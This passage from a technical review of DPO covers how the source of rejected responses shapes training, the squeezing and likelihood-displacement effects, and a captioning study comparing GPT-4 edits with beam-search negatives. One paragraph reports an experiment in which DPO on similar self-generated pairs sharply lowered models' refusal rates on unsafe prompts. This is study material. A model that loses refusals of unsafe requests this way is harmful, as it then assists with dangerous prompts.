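Even unfiltered samples gave most of the improvement over SFT. Filtering added about 0.2 points, and using more rejected responses added a little more. On six other tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average with one filtered sample was almost the same as with SPIN, so the benefit was mainly in chat. The comparison covers only SPIN's first round, although SPIN needs repeated rounds to get its best results.

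Liu, Song and colleagues filtered out the rejected responses most similar to the chosen one and used a reward model to check how many of the rest scored below it. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but beyond a point the trained model got worse. The remaining responses were more likely to be off-topic or easy to tell apart from the chosen one. For a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, they discarded only the most similar quarter.

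A text-similarity filter would work poorly for captions, because "Puppy runs outside" and "Cat runs outside" are about equally close to the human caption in wording, and only the image shows which is wrong.

Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, kept the similar responses but ranked them. Their loss extends DPO to many rejected responses at once. With 11 samples per prompt from a 3-billion-parameter model, treating all of them as equally bad gave a win rate of 56% against the human answers, as judged by GPT-3.5. Ranking the samples by similarity to the human answer raised the win rate to 64.3%. Ranking trains the model to score a near-paraphrase below the human answer but above an irrelevant response, which makes more sense than pushing both down equally.

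More recently, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) kept DPO's original preference pairs and added a separate penalty on the reference model's greedy response. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the chosen response a lower likelihood than the rejected one. Since the greedy response may be good, this condition limits how often training lowers its likelihood. On AlpacaEval 2, the method achieved relative gains over the baselines of 5.3% with a Llama 3 model and 4.4% with a Gemma 2 model.

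### Beam candidates compared with random samples

Three groups have directly compared beam search with random sampling as a source of training candidates, in translation, summarisation and recommendation. In translation, Edunov and colleagues found that beam search gave better validation scores at every number of candidates they tried. Zhao and colleagues also found beam search better in summarisation, but the differences were small.

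The recommendation results come from *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Their language model reads a list of products a user has bought or reviewed and generates the title of the next one. They train it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of outputs and reinforces those with above-average rewards. NDCG@10 measures how near the top of a ten-item list the right product appears.

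| Experiment | Measure | Beam search | Alternative | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gain in ROUGE over SFT | 3.70% | 3.26% (diverse beam search) | 3.51% (nucleus) |
| Tan and colleagues | NDCG@10 | 0.1220 | 0.1122 (dynamic sampling) | 0.1044 |

In the summarisation experiment, the worst source achieved almost 90% of the best source's gain, and which source was best varied by dataset. Part of beam search's small lead may come from the evaluation, which also used beam search. Zhao and colleagues found that results were slightly better when training and evaluation used the same decoding method.

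In recommendation, the gap between beam search and ordinary sampling is much larger, at about 17%. Tan and colleagues attribute it to duplicates. The model can generate only titles in the catalogue and concentrates its probability on a few of them, so repeated samples often return the same product, while beam search returns distinct products. The duplication got worse as training went on, and dynamic sampling, which generates extra candidates and selects a varied subset, helped only partly.

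Open-ended captions are less prone to this problem because a model can word the same description in many ways. Beam search's guarantee is also weaker for captions, since distinct captions can mean the same thing, while distinct titles usually refer to different products.

Recommendation also has false negatives, because the reward is one for the product the user chose next and zero for every other, including products the user would have liked. Tan and colleagues added a larger penalty for unchosen products that the model ranked highly, and NDCG@10 rose from 0.1220 to 0.1256. Penalising likely outputs can therefore help despite imperfect labels, at least when the goal is to predict one recorded choice. A caption can be worded correctly in many ways, so the same penalty could fall on many correct answers.

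None of these three comparisons used DPO, and all scored the candidates before training on them. Their results favour beam search for finding useful candidates, but none tested rejecting a beam candidate merely because it differs from the human response.

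## Why would the source of the rejected response change what DPO learns?

The source of the rejected response can change what DPO learns, even though DPO initially gives every pair the same weight. It can affect both which policy minimizes the loss and which other responses gain or lose probability during training.

### The policy with the lowest loss

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the lowest-loss policy for any given source of pairs. For a fixed prompt, let C(y) be the probability that response y is the chosen response in a pair, and R(y) the probability that it is the rejected one. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently and that the policy can be any probability distribution. In their proof, they differentiate with respect to the whole policy, but comparing two responses at a time gives the same result.

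Take any two responses, a and b. The data contain pairs with a chosen and b rejected at a rate of C(a) × R(b), and pairs the other way round at a rate of C(b) × R(a). On these pairs, DPO is a logistic regression, so the loss is lowest when σ(β × [Δ(a) − Δ(b)]) equals the share in which a is the chosen response. Converting that share to log-odds gives

β × [Δ(a) − Δ(b)] = log[C(a) / R(a)] − log[C(b) / R(b)]

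Setting β × Δ(y) to log[C(y) / R(y)] plus a constant satisfies this equation for every pair at once. Since Δ(y) is the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), the best policy is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ [C(y) / R(y)]^(1/β) × π_ref(y | x)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The result holds whether or not the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

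If β is 1 and the rejected responses are random samples from the reference model, R(y) and π_ref(y | x) cancel, and the best policy is C(y), the distribution of chosen responses. SFT on the same chosen responses has the same optimum, so in this case the rejected responses add nothing to the final policy.

Rejected responses from other sources lead DPO to a different result. Suppose a policy can give only three captions for the kitten photograph. "A kitten runs across the lawn" is correct, "A kitten sleeps on the lawn" is the model's habitual error, and "A kitten flies across the lawn" is an error that an editor might insert deliberately. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The chosen caption is the correct one 90% of the time, and labelling mistakes make it each of the other two 5% of the time. The table compares three sources of rejected captions, with β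 set to 1.

| Source of rejected captions | Share of runs / sleeps / flies among them | Final "runs" | Final "sleeps" | Final "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples from the reference model | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mostly planted errors | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Mostly the model's top output | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

For planted errors, the formula gives 18 × 0.30 = 5.4 for "runs", 1 × 0.60 = 0.6 for "sleeps" and 0.056 × 0.10 = 0.006 for "flies". Dividing each by their total gives the probabilities shown.

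Training with planted errors almost eliminates "flies" but leaves the habitual error, "sleeps", at 0.10, twice its probability with random samples. "Sleeps" is as common among the rejected captions as among the chosen ones, so the data contain no evidence against it, and it loses probability only because "runs" gains so much. The correct caption ends at 0.90 with either source, so a benchmark that counts correct captions would show no difference. That fits Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of rejected responses often matters little. But a benchmark that counts "sleeps" errors would find twice as many with planted errors as with random samples.

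The last row is closer to beam search. Concentrating the rejected captions on "sleeps" nearly removes it. But suppose the reference probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, with the top output already correct, and that the rejected captions were 90% this correct caption and 5% each of the two errors. The chosen and rejected distributions would then be identical, so every ratio would be 1 and DPO would not change the policy. The policy would still be wrong 40% of the time, whereas SFT on the same chosen captions would cut its errors to 10%. Discarding pairs with two identical captions would not help, because their loss is constant and they have no effect on training.

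In practice, β is much smaller than 1. Pan and colleagues give a common range of 0.03 to 0.1. With a β of 0.1, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, and the correct caption ends up with more than 99.999999% of the probability in all three rows of the table. Real training stops long before it reaches those probabilities, so the source of the rejected response matters mostly because it affects how the model changes during training.

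### Why random samples make DPO resemble SFT

Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed but each rejected response is a fresh sample from the current policy. The resemblance to SFT then extends to small values of β. It comes from a cancellation that holds for any probability distribution:

Σ π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = 0

The sums run over all responses. The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to one, so their total can't change. This means that equal pushes on a policy's own random samples cancel on average. With a small β, the pairs keep weights near 0.5, the pushes on the rejected responses are nearly equal, and the gradient of the loss is approximately

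(β/2) × ∇[ SFT loss + (β/2) × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. So in this version the chosen responses do the teaching, and the rejected ones mainly hold the policy near its starting point. Pan and colleagues' training runs with the two methods gave similar scores.

Beam search breaks the cancellation, so the rejected responses it produces have their own effect on training. This effect is useful when the model's top responses are wrong and harmful when they are right.

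The chosen responses also appear to be the main influence when a real model is trained with rejected responses it didn't generate. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measures the two halves of the DPO gradient separately for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, trained on UltraFeedback. The chosen half did most to move the model toward its targets. The rejected half had no clear effect on prompts like those in training, but it did affect responses to unfamiliar prompts later in training.

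### Responses that never appear in the data

Minimal edits violate the independence assumption behind the formula, because each correct caption is compared only with its own incorrectly edited version. If the data contain only the "runs" and "flies" captions, with "runs" always preferred, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

Suppose two policies are trained from the same reference model. One gives "runs", "sleeps" and "flies" probabilities of 0.39, 0.60 and 0.01. The other gives them 0.039, 0.96 and 0.001, so it makes its habitual error, "sleeps", almost every time. "Runs" is 39 times as likely as "flies" under both policies, so their DPO losses on that pair are equal.

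Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, it will still do so after the probabilities of all the responses in the data are rescaled by a common factor and the remaining probability is distributed among other responses in any way. They also prove, as do Pan and colleagues, that a gradient step leaves the log-ratio of an absent response unchanged. On this account, training on planted errors can't correct "sleeps" unless the editor happens to write it, whereas the model's own outputs will often include it.

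That proof treats each response as if training could adjust it separately, but in a real model, responses share parameters. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability. When they used many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses lost probability. Because parameters are shared, training on planted errors might also correct mistakes they don't contain. For example, a model that learns to check "flies" against the image might also start checking "sleeps". Own-output negatives depend less on this generalisation.

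Coverage also matters for chosen responses. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can't teach a response to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, because the formula multiplies by that probability.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examine where the probability goes when training pushes a response down. At each position, a language model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. If a gradient step of size η pushes down one rejected token, the logits change as follows:

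- the rejected token's logit falls by η × (1 − its probability)
- every other token's logit rises by η × its own probability

The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest boost. Tokens with smaller boosts can still lose probability because the softmax denominator has grown.

For example, suppose the policy has written "A kitten" and its most likely next word is "sleeps", a habitual error. The table shows one step with η = 1, applied either to the unlikely word "flies" or to "sleeps".

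| Next word | Before | After pushing down "flies" | After pushing down "sleeps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleeps | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| runs | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| plays | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| flies | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down "flies" lowers its probability by less than 0.01, yet the probability of "sleeps" rises by 0.10, with nearly all of the gain coming from "runs" and "plays". This is called the squeezing effect, and it is worst for unlikely rejected responses because they have almost no probability to lose, so the most likely word's gain has to come from the other words. Pushing down "sleeps" frees enough probability for every other word to gain, including the correct one.

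Ren and Sutherland prove that in this simple model the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains it. Other tokens tend to lose probability too, and this tendency is stronger when the model is already confident. In a simulation with 50 possible outputs of nearly equal probability, pushing one down spread the lost probability evenly over the rest. When a few outputs held most of the probability, pushing down the top one mainly raised the next most likely outputs. Pushing down an output with a probability of about 0.00001 instead raised the top output and lowered all the others, including the next most likely ones.

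They found a similar pattern in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained by DPO on fixed pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text, and nearly all of these became less likely. To find where the probability went, they took the model's top token at each position of the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities. In one run, this total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen only from −130 to −90.

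If unlikely negatives cause the damage, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then applying DPO as usual. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the modified SFT produced a slightly worse model than ordinary SFT before DPO, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. Squeezing also weakened, as predicted. However, the extra SFT changed the reference model and doubled the number of SFT examples, so the win rates don't show whether weaker squeezing caused the improvement.

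Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to vision-language models. They attribute squeezing to easy negatives, and CW-DPO's cooling factor is meant to reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of those negatives.

The table shows only the effect of pushing down the rejected word, but DPO also raises the chosen one. In a minimal edit, raising "runs" by the same step lowers every other word's logit by η times that word's probability, which exactly offsets the boosts from pushing down "flies". The net change is +η for "runs" and −η for "flies". In the example, "runs" would rise from 0.20 to 0.41 and "sleeps" would fall to 0.52.

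Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the pushes cancel like this when the preceding text is identical, and expect squeezing to dominate when it differs. A one-word edit leaves the text before it unchanged, so the pushes cancel at the word that makes the caption unlikely. After that word the contexts differ, but the remaining words are often likely in both. Squeezing should therefore be more of a risk with unrelated answers from another model than with tight edits, even when both have low probability.

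A rejected caption from the model's own beam search starts out likely, but DPO updates lower its probability. Late in a long run on fixed pairs, it can become unlikely enough to cause squeezing. GRPO avoids this problem by generating new responses at every iteration, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes.

### Likelihood displacement and similar pairs

Squeezing can lower the probability of a chosen response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found another cause in *Unintentional Unalignment*, which depends on how similarly the model represents the chosen and rejected responses. They call this drop in probability likelihood displacement, and describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

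In their simplest experiments, a model says in one word whether it agrees with a statement. After SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained, so the displacement was benign.

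The text before these words is identical, so adding the two logit pushes can't explain the fall. It comes from how the model computes its logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state, the model's internal representation of the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which changes every other token's logit too.

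Suppose the vectors are single numbers: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training increases the hidden state. If it increases by 2, the logits change by −4, −2 and +2. If the initial probabilities were 0.10 for "Never", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Yes", they become 0.004, 0.24 and 0.76. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

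For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let H(y) be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of response y. Then

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − ‖H(chosen)‖²

A higher score predicts more severe displacement, meaning a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Experiments tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement, for every model tested. The chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost it in the highest-scoring ones.

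In a minimal edit, the two sums are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero. Two very different responses with sums of similar size have a negative score. The measure therefore suggests a greater risk for minimal edits than for looser comparisons. But similar wording alone was not a reliable warning. When Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group. UltraFeedback pairs are separate answers to the same prompt, so this result doesn't settle what happens with one-word edits.

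High-scoring pairs also often had a longer rejected response, because the hidden states of different responses usually have positive inner products and extra tokens add more of them. POVID's rejected responses are usually the longer ones, so they may encourage displacement.

A safety experiment shows that pairs sampled from the model's own outputs can also be too similar. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model they were about to train, and marked refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

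Training on pairs from a range of other models, with human labels, caused no such fall. Squeezing alone would predict the opposite, since the model's own responses should be more likely under the model. But the two datasets also differ in their labels and probably in how often they pair two refusals. Training on only the 5% of own-output pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented the fall, which suggests that similarity contributed more to it than the source did. A human caption and a beam-search error may differ more than two refusals do, but a pair of correct captions could cause a similar problem.

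### How the rejected response can dominate

*Rethinking DPO* describes another problem, this one in the loss itself. The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability has a factor of one divided by that probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. At the start of training, lowering the rejected probability by a small amount improves the loss four times as much as raising the chosen one by the same amount. The table shows the effects of some larger changes with a β of 0.1.

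| Change | Chosen | Rejected | Difference in log-ratios | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Raise the chosen response as far as possible | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.653 |
| Lower only the rejected response | 0.4 | 0.001 | 4.61 | 0.489 |
| Lower both | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.489 |

Raising the probability of the chosen response can reduce the DPO loss only by a limited amount, because that probability can't exceed 1, whereas the log probability of the rejected response can fall without limit.

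The factor of four overstates the imbalance in actual training, because updates change logits and not probabilities directly. As a response becomes very unlikely, a given change in its logit has less effect on its probability, which cancels the growth of the derivative. The push on its log-probability stays bounded, with the same coefficient as the push on the chosen response. Even so, the direction of the prediction held when *Rethinking DPO* trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, and the rejected one fell faster.

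The proposed remedy, Bounded DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. If the two are weighted equally, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, which limits what training can gain by lowering the rejected response's probability. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.15 with Bounded DPO and 25.25 with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.28 with Bounded DPO and 72.73 with DPO. These scores come from single runs, and the theory covers only one pair per prompt.

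The DPO loss uses log probabilities, so the source of the rejected response determines how much probability each improvement in the loss moves. Cutting the probability of a planted error from 0.001 to 0.0001 improves the loss as much as cutting that of a habitual error from 0.6 to 0.06, if nothing else changes. But the first cut frees less than a thousandth of the policy's probability, while the second frees more than half. Much of the apparent progress on unlikely rejected responses could therefore barely change what the model writes.

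### The opposing predictions

The case for using the policy's own outputs as negatives is that they contain errors the policy really makes. Making those errors less likely moves a useful amount of probability and should cause less squeezing, at least early in training. The case for planted errors is that their labels are more reliable and each pair can isolate one detail. If the edit is small, the cancellation at the edited word also protects against squeezing, though the two responses' hidden states may be similar enough to cause displacement.

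The better source of rejected captions should depend on how accurate the policy already is. If the policy's top captions are wrong for 60% of images, unchecked beam search will usually produce a rejected caption with a real error. If they are wrong for 5%, about 19 in 20 of the rejected captions from beam search will be correct, and planted errors should have the advantage. Checking the beam candidates would remove much of that advantage, since the remaining rejected captions would be both wrong and likely under the policy.

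The theory also predicts that losses which weaken the push on unlikely rejected responses will help most when the rejected responses are unlikely, and less when they come from the top of the policy's own beam. If a new loss helps equally in both cases, protection from squeezing is probably not the main reason for its gain.

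## What happened when one study replaced GPT-4 negatives with beam-search negatives?

In the CW-DPO study, researchers trained a vision-language model with plain DPO and with CW-DPO. For each method, they used GPT-4's edits as the rejected captions in one condition and the model's own beam-search outputs in the other. CW-DPO outscored DPO by almost the same amount with both sources. The conference paper by Zhang and colleagues mentions this experiment in one sentence, and the results are in an appendix to the 2025 preprint.

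### The first stage

The model is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues use 75% of the training data for a modified form of SFT and the other 25% for preference training. On COCO, the SFT share is about 85,000 examples, which would leave about 28,000 for preference training.

Writing NLL for the negative log-likelihood, −log π(y | x), the loss for the first stage is

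loss = NLL(correct) + λ × max(0, C − NLL(incorrect))

where each NLL is an average over a batch of examples. By default, λ is 0.1 and C is 4.

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second is a penalty that applies only when the incorrect captions are too likely, meaning their average NLL is below C. If their NLL averages 3, the penalty is 0.1 × (4 − 3) = 0.1, and training can remove it by making those captions less likely.

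The paper's text describes the constraint as having the opposite effect, stopping training from making incorrect captions too unlikely. The formula does not do this, because an incorrect caption with an NLL of 40 incurs no penalty. As written, the first stage adds a mild push against incorrect captions, one-tenth as strong as the SFT term, and the push stops once they are unlikely enough.

How often the penalty acts depends on how the code computes NLL. The formula uses the probability of the whole caption, so a C of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%. Even the correct kitten caption from the earlier example, with an NLL of 9.9, is far less likely than that, so the penalty would rarely act. If the code instead averages NLL over tokens, as many training programs do, the threshold becomes about 1.8% per token, and the penalty would act on almost any fluent caption.

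Zhang and colleagues do report one result that fits their description. On 1,000 validation images, the model's predictions stayed more spread out during the modified SFT than during ordinary SFT. Training against incorrect captions could cause this indirectly. They share most of their words with the correct captions, so making them less likely may also keep the model from becoming too confident in the shared words. The modified SFT's slightly higher training loss is consistent with this.

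### The cooling weight

The model from the first stage becomes both the starting policy and the reference model for the second. The second-stage loss is the DPO loss with one extra factor, w, which the researchers call the cooling weight:

loss = −log σ( β × [Δ(chosen) − w × Δ(rejected)] )

w = σ( (ℓ − floor) / τ )

Here ℓ is the current policy's average log-probability per token for the rejected caption. The floor is −3 by default, and τ, which controls how gradually the weight changes, is 1. The table shows the resulting weights.

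| Average log-probability per token | Equivalent probability per token | Cooling weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | 0.88 |
| −2 | 14% | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 0.50 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.27 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.12 |
| −7 | 0.09% | 0.02 |

The weight never reaches 1 with these settings. Its maximum, for a caption in which every token is certain, is about 0.95.

In the kitten example, the rejected caption, "A kitten flies across the lawn", starts with a log-probability of −13.8. If each of its six words is one token, the average is −2.3 and the weight is 0.67. Suppose training then lowers its log-probability by 3 and raises the chosen caption's by 2, as in the earlier worked example with a β of 0.1. The rejected caption's average falls to −2.8 and its weight to 0.55. At this point, DPO would multiply both captions' gradients by 0.038, while CW-DPO would multiply the chosen caption's by 0.041 and the rejected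 caption's by 0.023.

Cooling slightly strengthens the push on the chosen caption because it shrinks the difference inside the sigmoid, which makes the update larger. When w is close to zero, the push on the chosen caption is almost all that remains, so the update resembles an SFT step on a human caption.

Zhang and colleagues treat w as a constant when they derive the gradient, although it depends on the policy. Lowering the rejected caption's probability makes Δ(rejected) more negative, which reduces the loss, but it also shrinks w, which increases the loss. For a very unlikely caption, the increase is larger, so differentiating through w would start to make the rejected caption more likely again. With w held constant at each step, the gradient still lowers the rejected caption's probability, but more weakly as the caption becomes less likely.

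The researchers also wrote rejected captions at three levels of difficulty for each of three photographs and tracked the weight during training. The weight dropped quickly for the obviously wrong captions, more slowly for the intermediate ones, and stayed high longest for the plausible ones. DPO's own sigmoid factor is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, so it can't yet make this distinction.

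*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later method for vision-language models, scales down only the rejected term, like CW-DPO. It does so once the gap between the two responses exceeds a target that grows with their length, whereas CW-DPO does so when the rejected response is unlikely.

### How the researchers changed the rejected captions

Zhang and colleagues describe CW-DPO's rejected captions as primarily on-policy, but GPT-4o writes them in the main experiments. The beam-search experiment is closer to the method as described.

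In both versions, the chosen response is the human caption. The preprint's appendix calls the editing model GPT-4, while the main text calls it GPT-4o. For the beam-search version, the researchers picked the rejected response at random from candidates that the first-stage model generated with a beam width of 5. They kept all other training settings the same and reused the original results for the GPT-4 version.

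Beam candidates, unlike GPT-4's edits, have their own wording and may be correct, so a difference in scores between the two sources combines the effects of authorship, wording and accuracy.

### What BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure

The evaluation compares each generated caption with human captions of the same photograph. BLEU-4 is the version of BLEU that uses sequences of up to four words. If p₁ is the share of single words in the generated captions that also appear in the human ones, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on, then

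BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty lowers the score when the generated captions are shorter than the human ones. The calculation pools the counts over the whole test set. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) introduced COCO's caption data and evaluation server in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. They warn there that BLEU works poorly on single sentences because they rarely contain the longer matches.

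The table compares two captions with the human caption, "A kitten runs across the lawn". The first is false, and the second is a correct paraphrase.

| Length of sequence | Matches in "A kitten flies across the lawn" | Matches in "A small cat runs across the grass" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| 2 words | 3 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 words | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 words | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

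The false caption has the larger share of matches at every length up to three words, so BLEU-4 is a weak test of whether training has removed the kind of error that GPT-4 inserts.

CIDEr gives more weight to informative words. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, multiply the frequency of each word sequence in a caption by the logarithm of

(number of images) / (number of images whose human captions contain the sequence)

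In a set of 5,000 images, "kitten" might appear in the captions of 50, so its factor is log 100, or 4.6. If "a" appears in the captions of every image, its factor is log 1, or zero. The weighted frequencies form a vector for each caption. For each sequence length from one to four words, CIDEr takes the average cosine similarity between the generated caption's vector and those of the human captions. It then averages the four results.

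COCO's server uses a version called CIDEr-D, which also penalises differences in length. Being six words longer than the human caption lowers a caption's similarity score by about 39%. CIDEr-D multiplies the result by 10, and captioning papers usually multiply it again by 100, so a score of 142.6 means 1.426 out of a possible 10.

Both metrics give higher scores to typical wording. Chen and colleagues collected an extra human caption for each test image and scored it against five others. On the scale used here, the human captions scored 85.4 on CIDEr-D and 21.7 on BLEU-4. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 128.8 and 31.2 before any of this training, but on different test images, so the comparison is rough. The model's higher scores don't show that it describes photographs better than people do, because people word their captions in many different ways and a model can learn to produce the most common wording.

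Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how human-like a caption is, and they note that the most human-like caption is often not the one people like best. The chosen responses in this experiment are also human captions, so a higher CIDEr score mainly shows that the model's captions have become more like the ones it was trained on.

### The results

The table gives the scores on COCO's test images. METEOR compares words, counting synonyms and shared stems as matches, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relationships described in the captions.

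| Rejected captions | Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SFT | 136.8 | 35.6 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4 edits | DPO | 137.2 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4 edits | CW-DPO | 142.6 | 39.6 | 30.4 | 25.8 |
| Beam search | DPO | 135.5 | 32.5 | 27.8 | 23.9 |
| Beam search | CW-DPO | 140.8 | 38.1 | 29.8 | 25.2 |

The four preference-trained models combine two methods with two sources of rejected responses, so comparing their CIDEr scores separates the effect of the method from that of the source.

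| | GPT-4 edits | Beam search | Difference between sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 137.2 | 135.5 | 1.7 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 140.8 | 1.8 |
| Difference between methods | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

DPO with beam-search negatives scored 135.5. Switching to CW-DPO alone added 5.3 points, and switching to GPT-4 edits alone added 1.7. Making both changes gave 142.6, only 0.1 more than the 142.5 expected if the two effects simply added up.

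An interaction of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from zero here. The scores are averages of five runs, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. They also report SFT and DPO scores of 136.5 and 136.9 in their main results, each 0.3 lower than in this experiment.

CW-DPO's gain is also slightly smaller with beam search on the other metrics, by 0.2 on both BLEU-4 and METEOR and by 0.3 on SPICE. The SPICE gain falls by almost a fifth, from 1.6 to 1.3, so the effects look less additive there than on CIDEr. All four metrics score the same captions, so their agreement is only weak evidence of a real interaction.

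The source effect is about a third of the method effect, but large enough to matter when comparing published methods. In the main results, CW-DPO's closest competitor on CIDEr is PPO, a reinforcement learning method, at 139.2. CW-DPO leads it by 3.4 points with GPT-4 edits and would lead by only 1.6 with beam search. This ratio applies only to these sources. Captions taken from unrelated photographs, for example, might produce a much larger source effect.

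The source of the rejected captions most visibly affects how plain DPO compares with SFT. On CIDEr, DPO scores 0.4 points above SFT with GPT-4 edits but 1.3 points below it with beam search, so on that metric alone, DPO could appear slightly helpful or harmful depending on the source. With either source, plain DPO is worse than SFT on the other three metrics, and CW-DPO is better than SFT on all four.

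### How the researchers interpret the results

In the appendix, the researchers describe CW-DPO's advantage as "robust and algorithm-driven". They reason that if the advantage came from GPT-4's high-quality captions, removing those captions should have shrunk it a great deal. It hardly changed, so they conclude that it comes from the algorithm, specifically the cooling weight. They also accept that the data matter, since both methods scored lower with beam-search negatives.

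This argument does show that CW-DPO's lead over plain DPO on COCO does not depend on GPT-4 writing the rejected captions. Crediting the cooling weight for that lead requires a further inference, because CW-DPO also includes the modified first stage.

The researchers attribute the lower scores to beam search producing more easy negatives, which make plain DPO vulnerable to the squeezing effect. They say cooling suppresses the harmful updates. But they define an easy negative as a caption with a low average log-probability, and beam search looks for captions with a high one.

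## Does that study show that the gain comes from the objective?

The study shows this only in part. CW-DPO's 5.4-point CIDEr lead over plain DPO barely changed when the rejected captions came from beam search, but the loss may not be the only cause of that lead. If CW-DPO also starts preference training from a better checkpoint, it would have that advantage with either source of rejected captions, and the lead would be just as steady.

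Zhang and colleagues call the cooling weight "the primary driver of these gains" in the preprint's abstract. In the conference abstract, they drop that phrase and credit the combination of smoothing and cooling. Their ablation, which removes or changes one component at a time, fits the later wording better.

### What each component adds

The table gives the ablation's CIDEr scores on COCO.

| Version | Change from the full method | CIDEr |
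|---|---|---|
| Full method | None | 142.6 |
| Fixed weight | The cooling weight keeps one value throughout | 141.5 |
| First stage alone | No preference training | 140.7 |
| Hard constraint | A hard limit replaces the soft penalty in the first stage | 139.2 |
| Ordinary SFT first | The first stage uses no incorrect captions | 138.9 |
| No first stage | CW-DPO starts from the pretrained model | 137.6 |
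| No negative filtering | Training includes extremely easy negatives | 137.4 |

The first stage alone scores 3.5 points above plain DPO's 137.2 and only 1.9 below the full method. Preference training with a fixed weight adds 0.8 points, and adapting the weight to each caption adds the remaining 1.1.

The incorrect captions in the first stage seem to matter more. Replacing smoothed SFT with ordinary SFT lowers the score by 3.7 points, even though the second stage still uses the cooling weight. Skipping the first stage lowers it by 5.0 points, but that also removes three-quarters of the training data.

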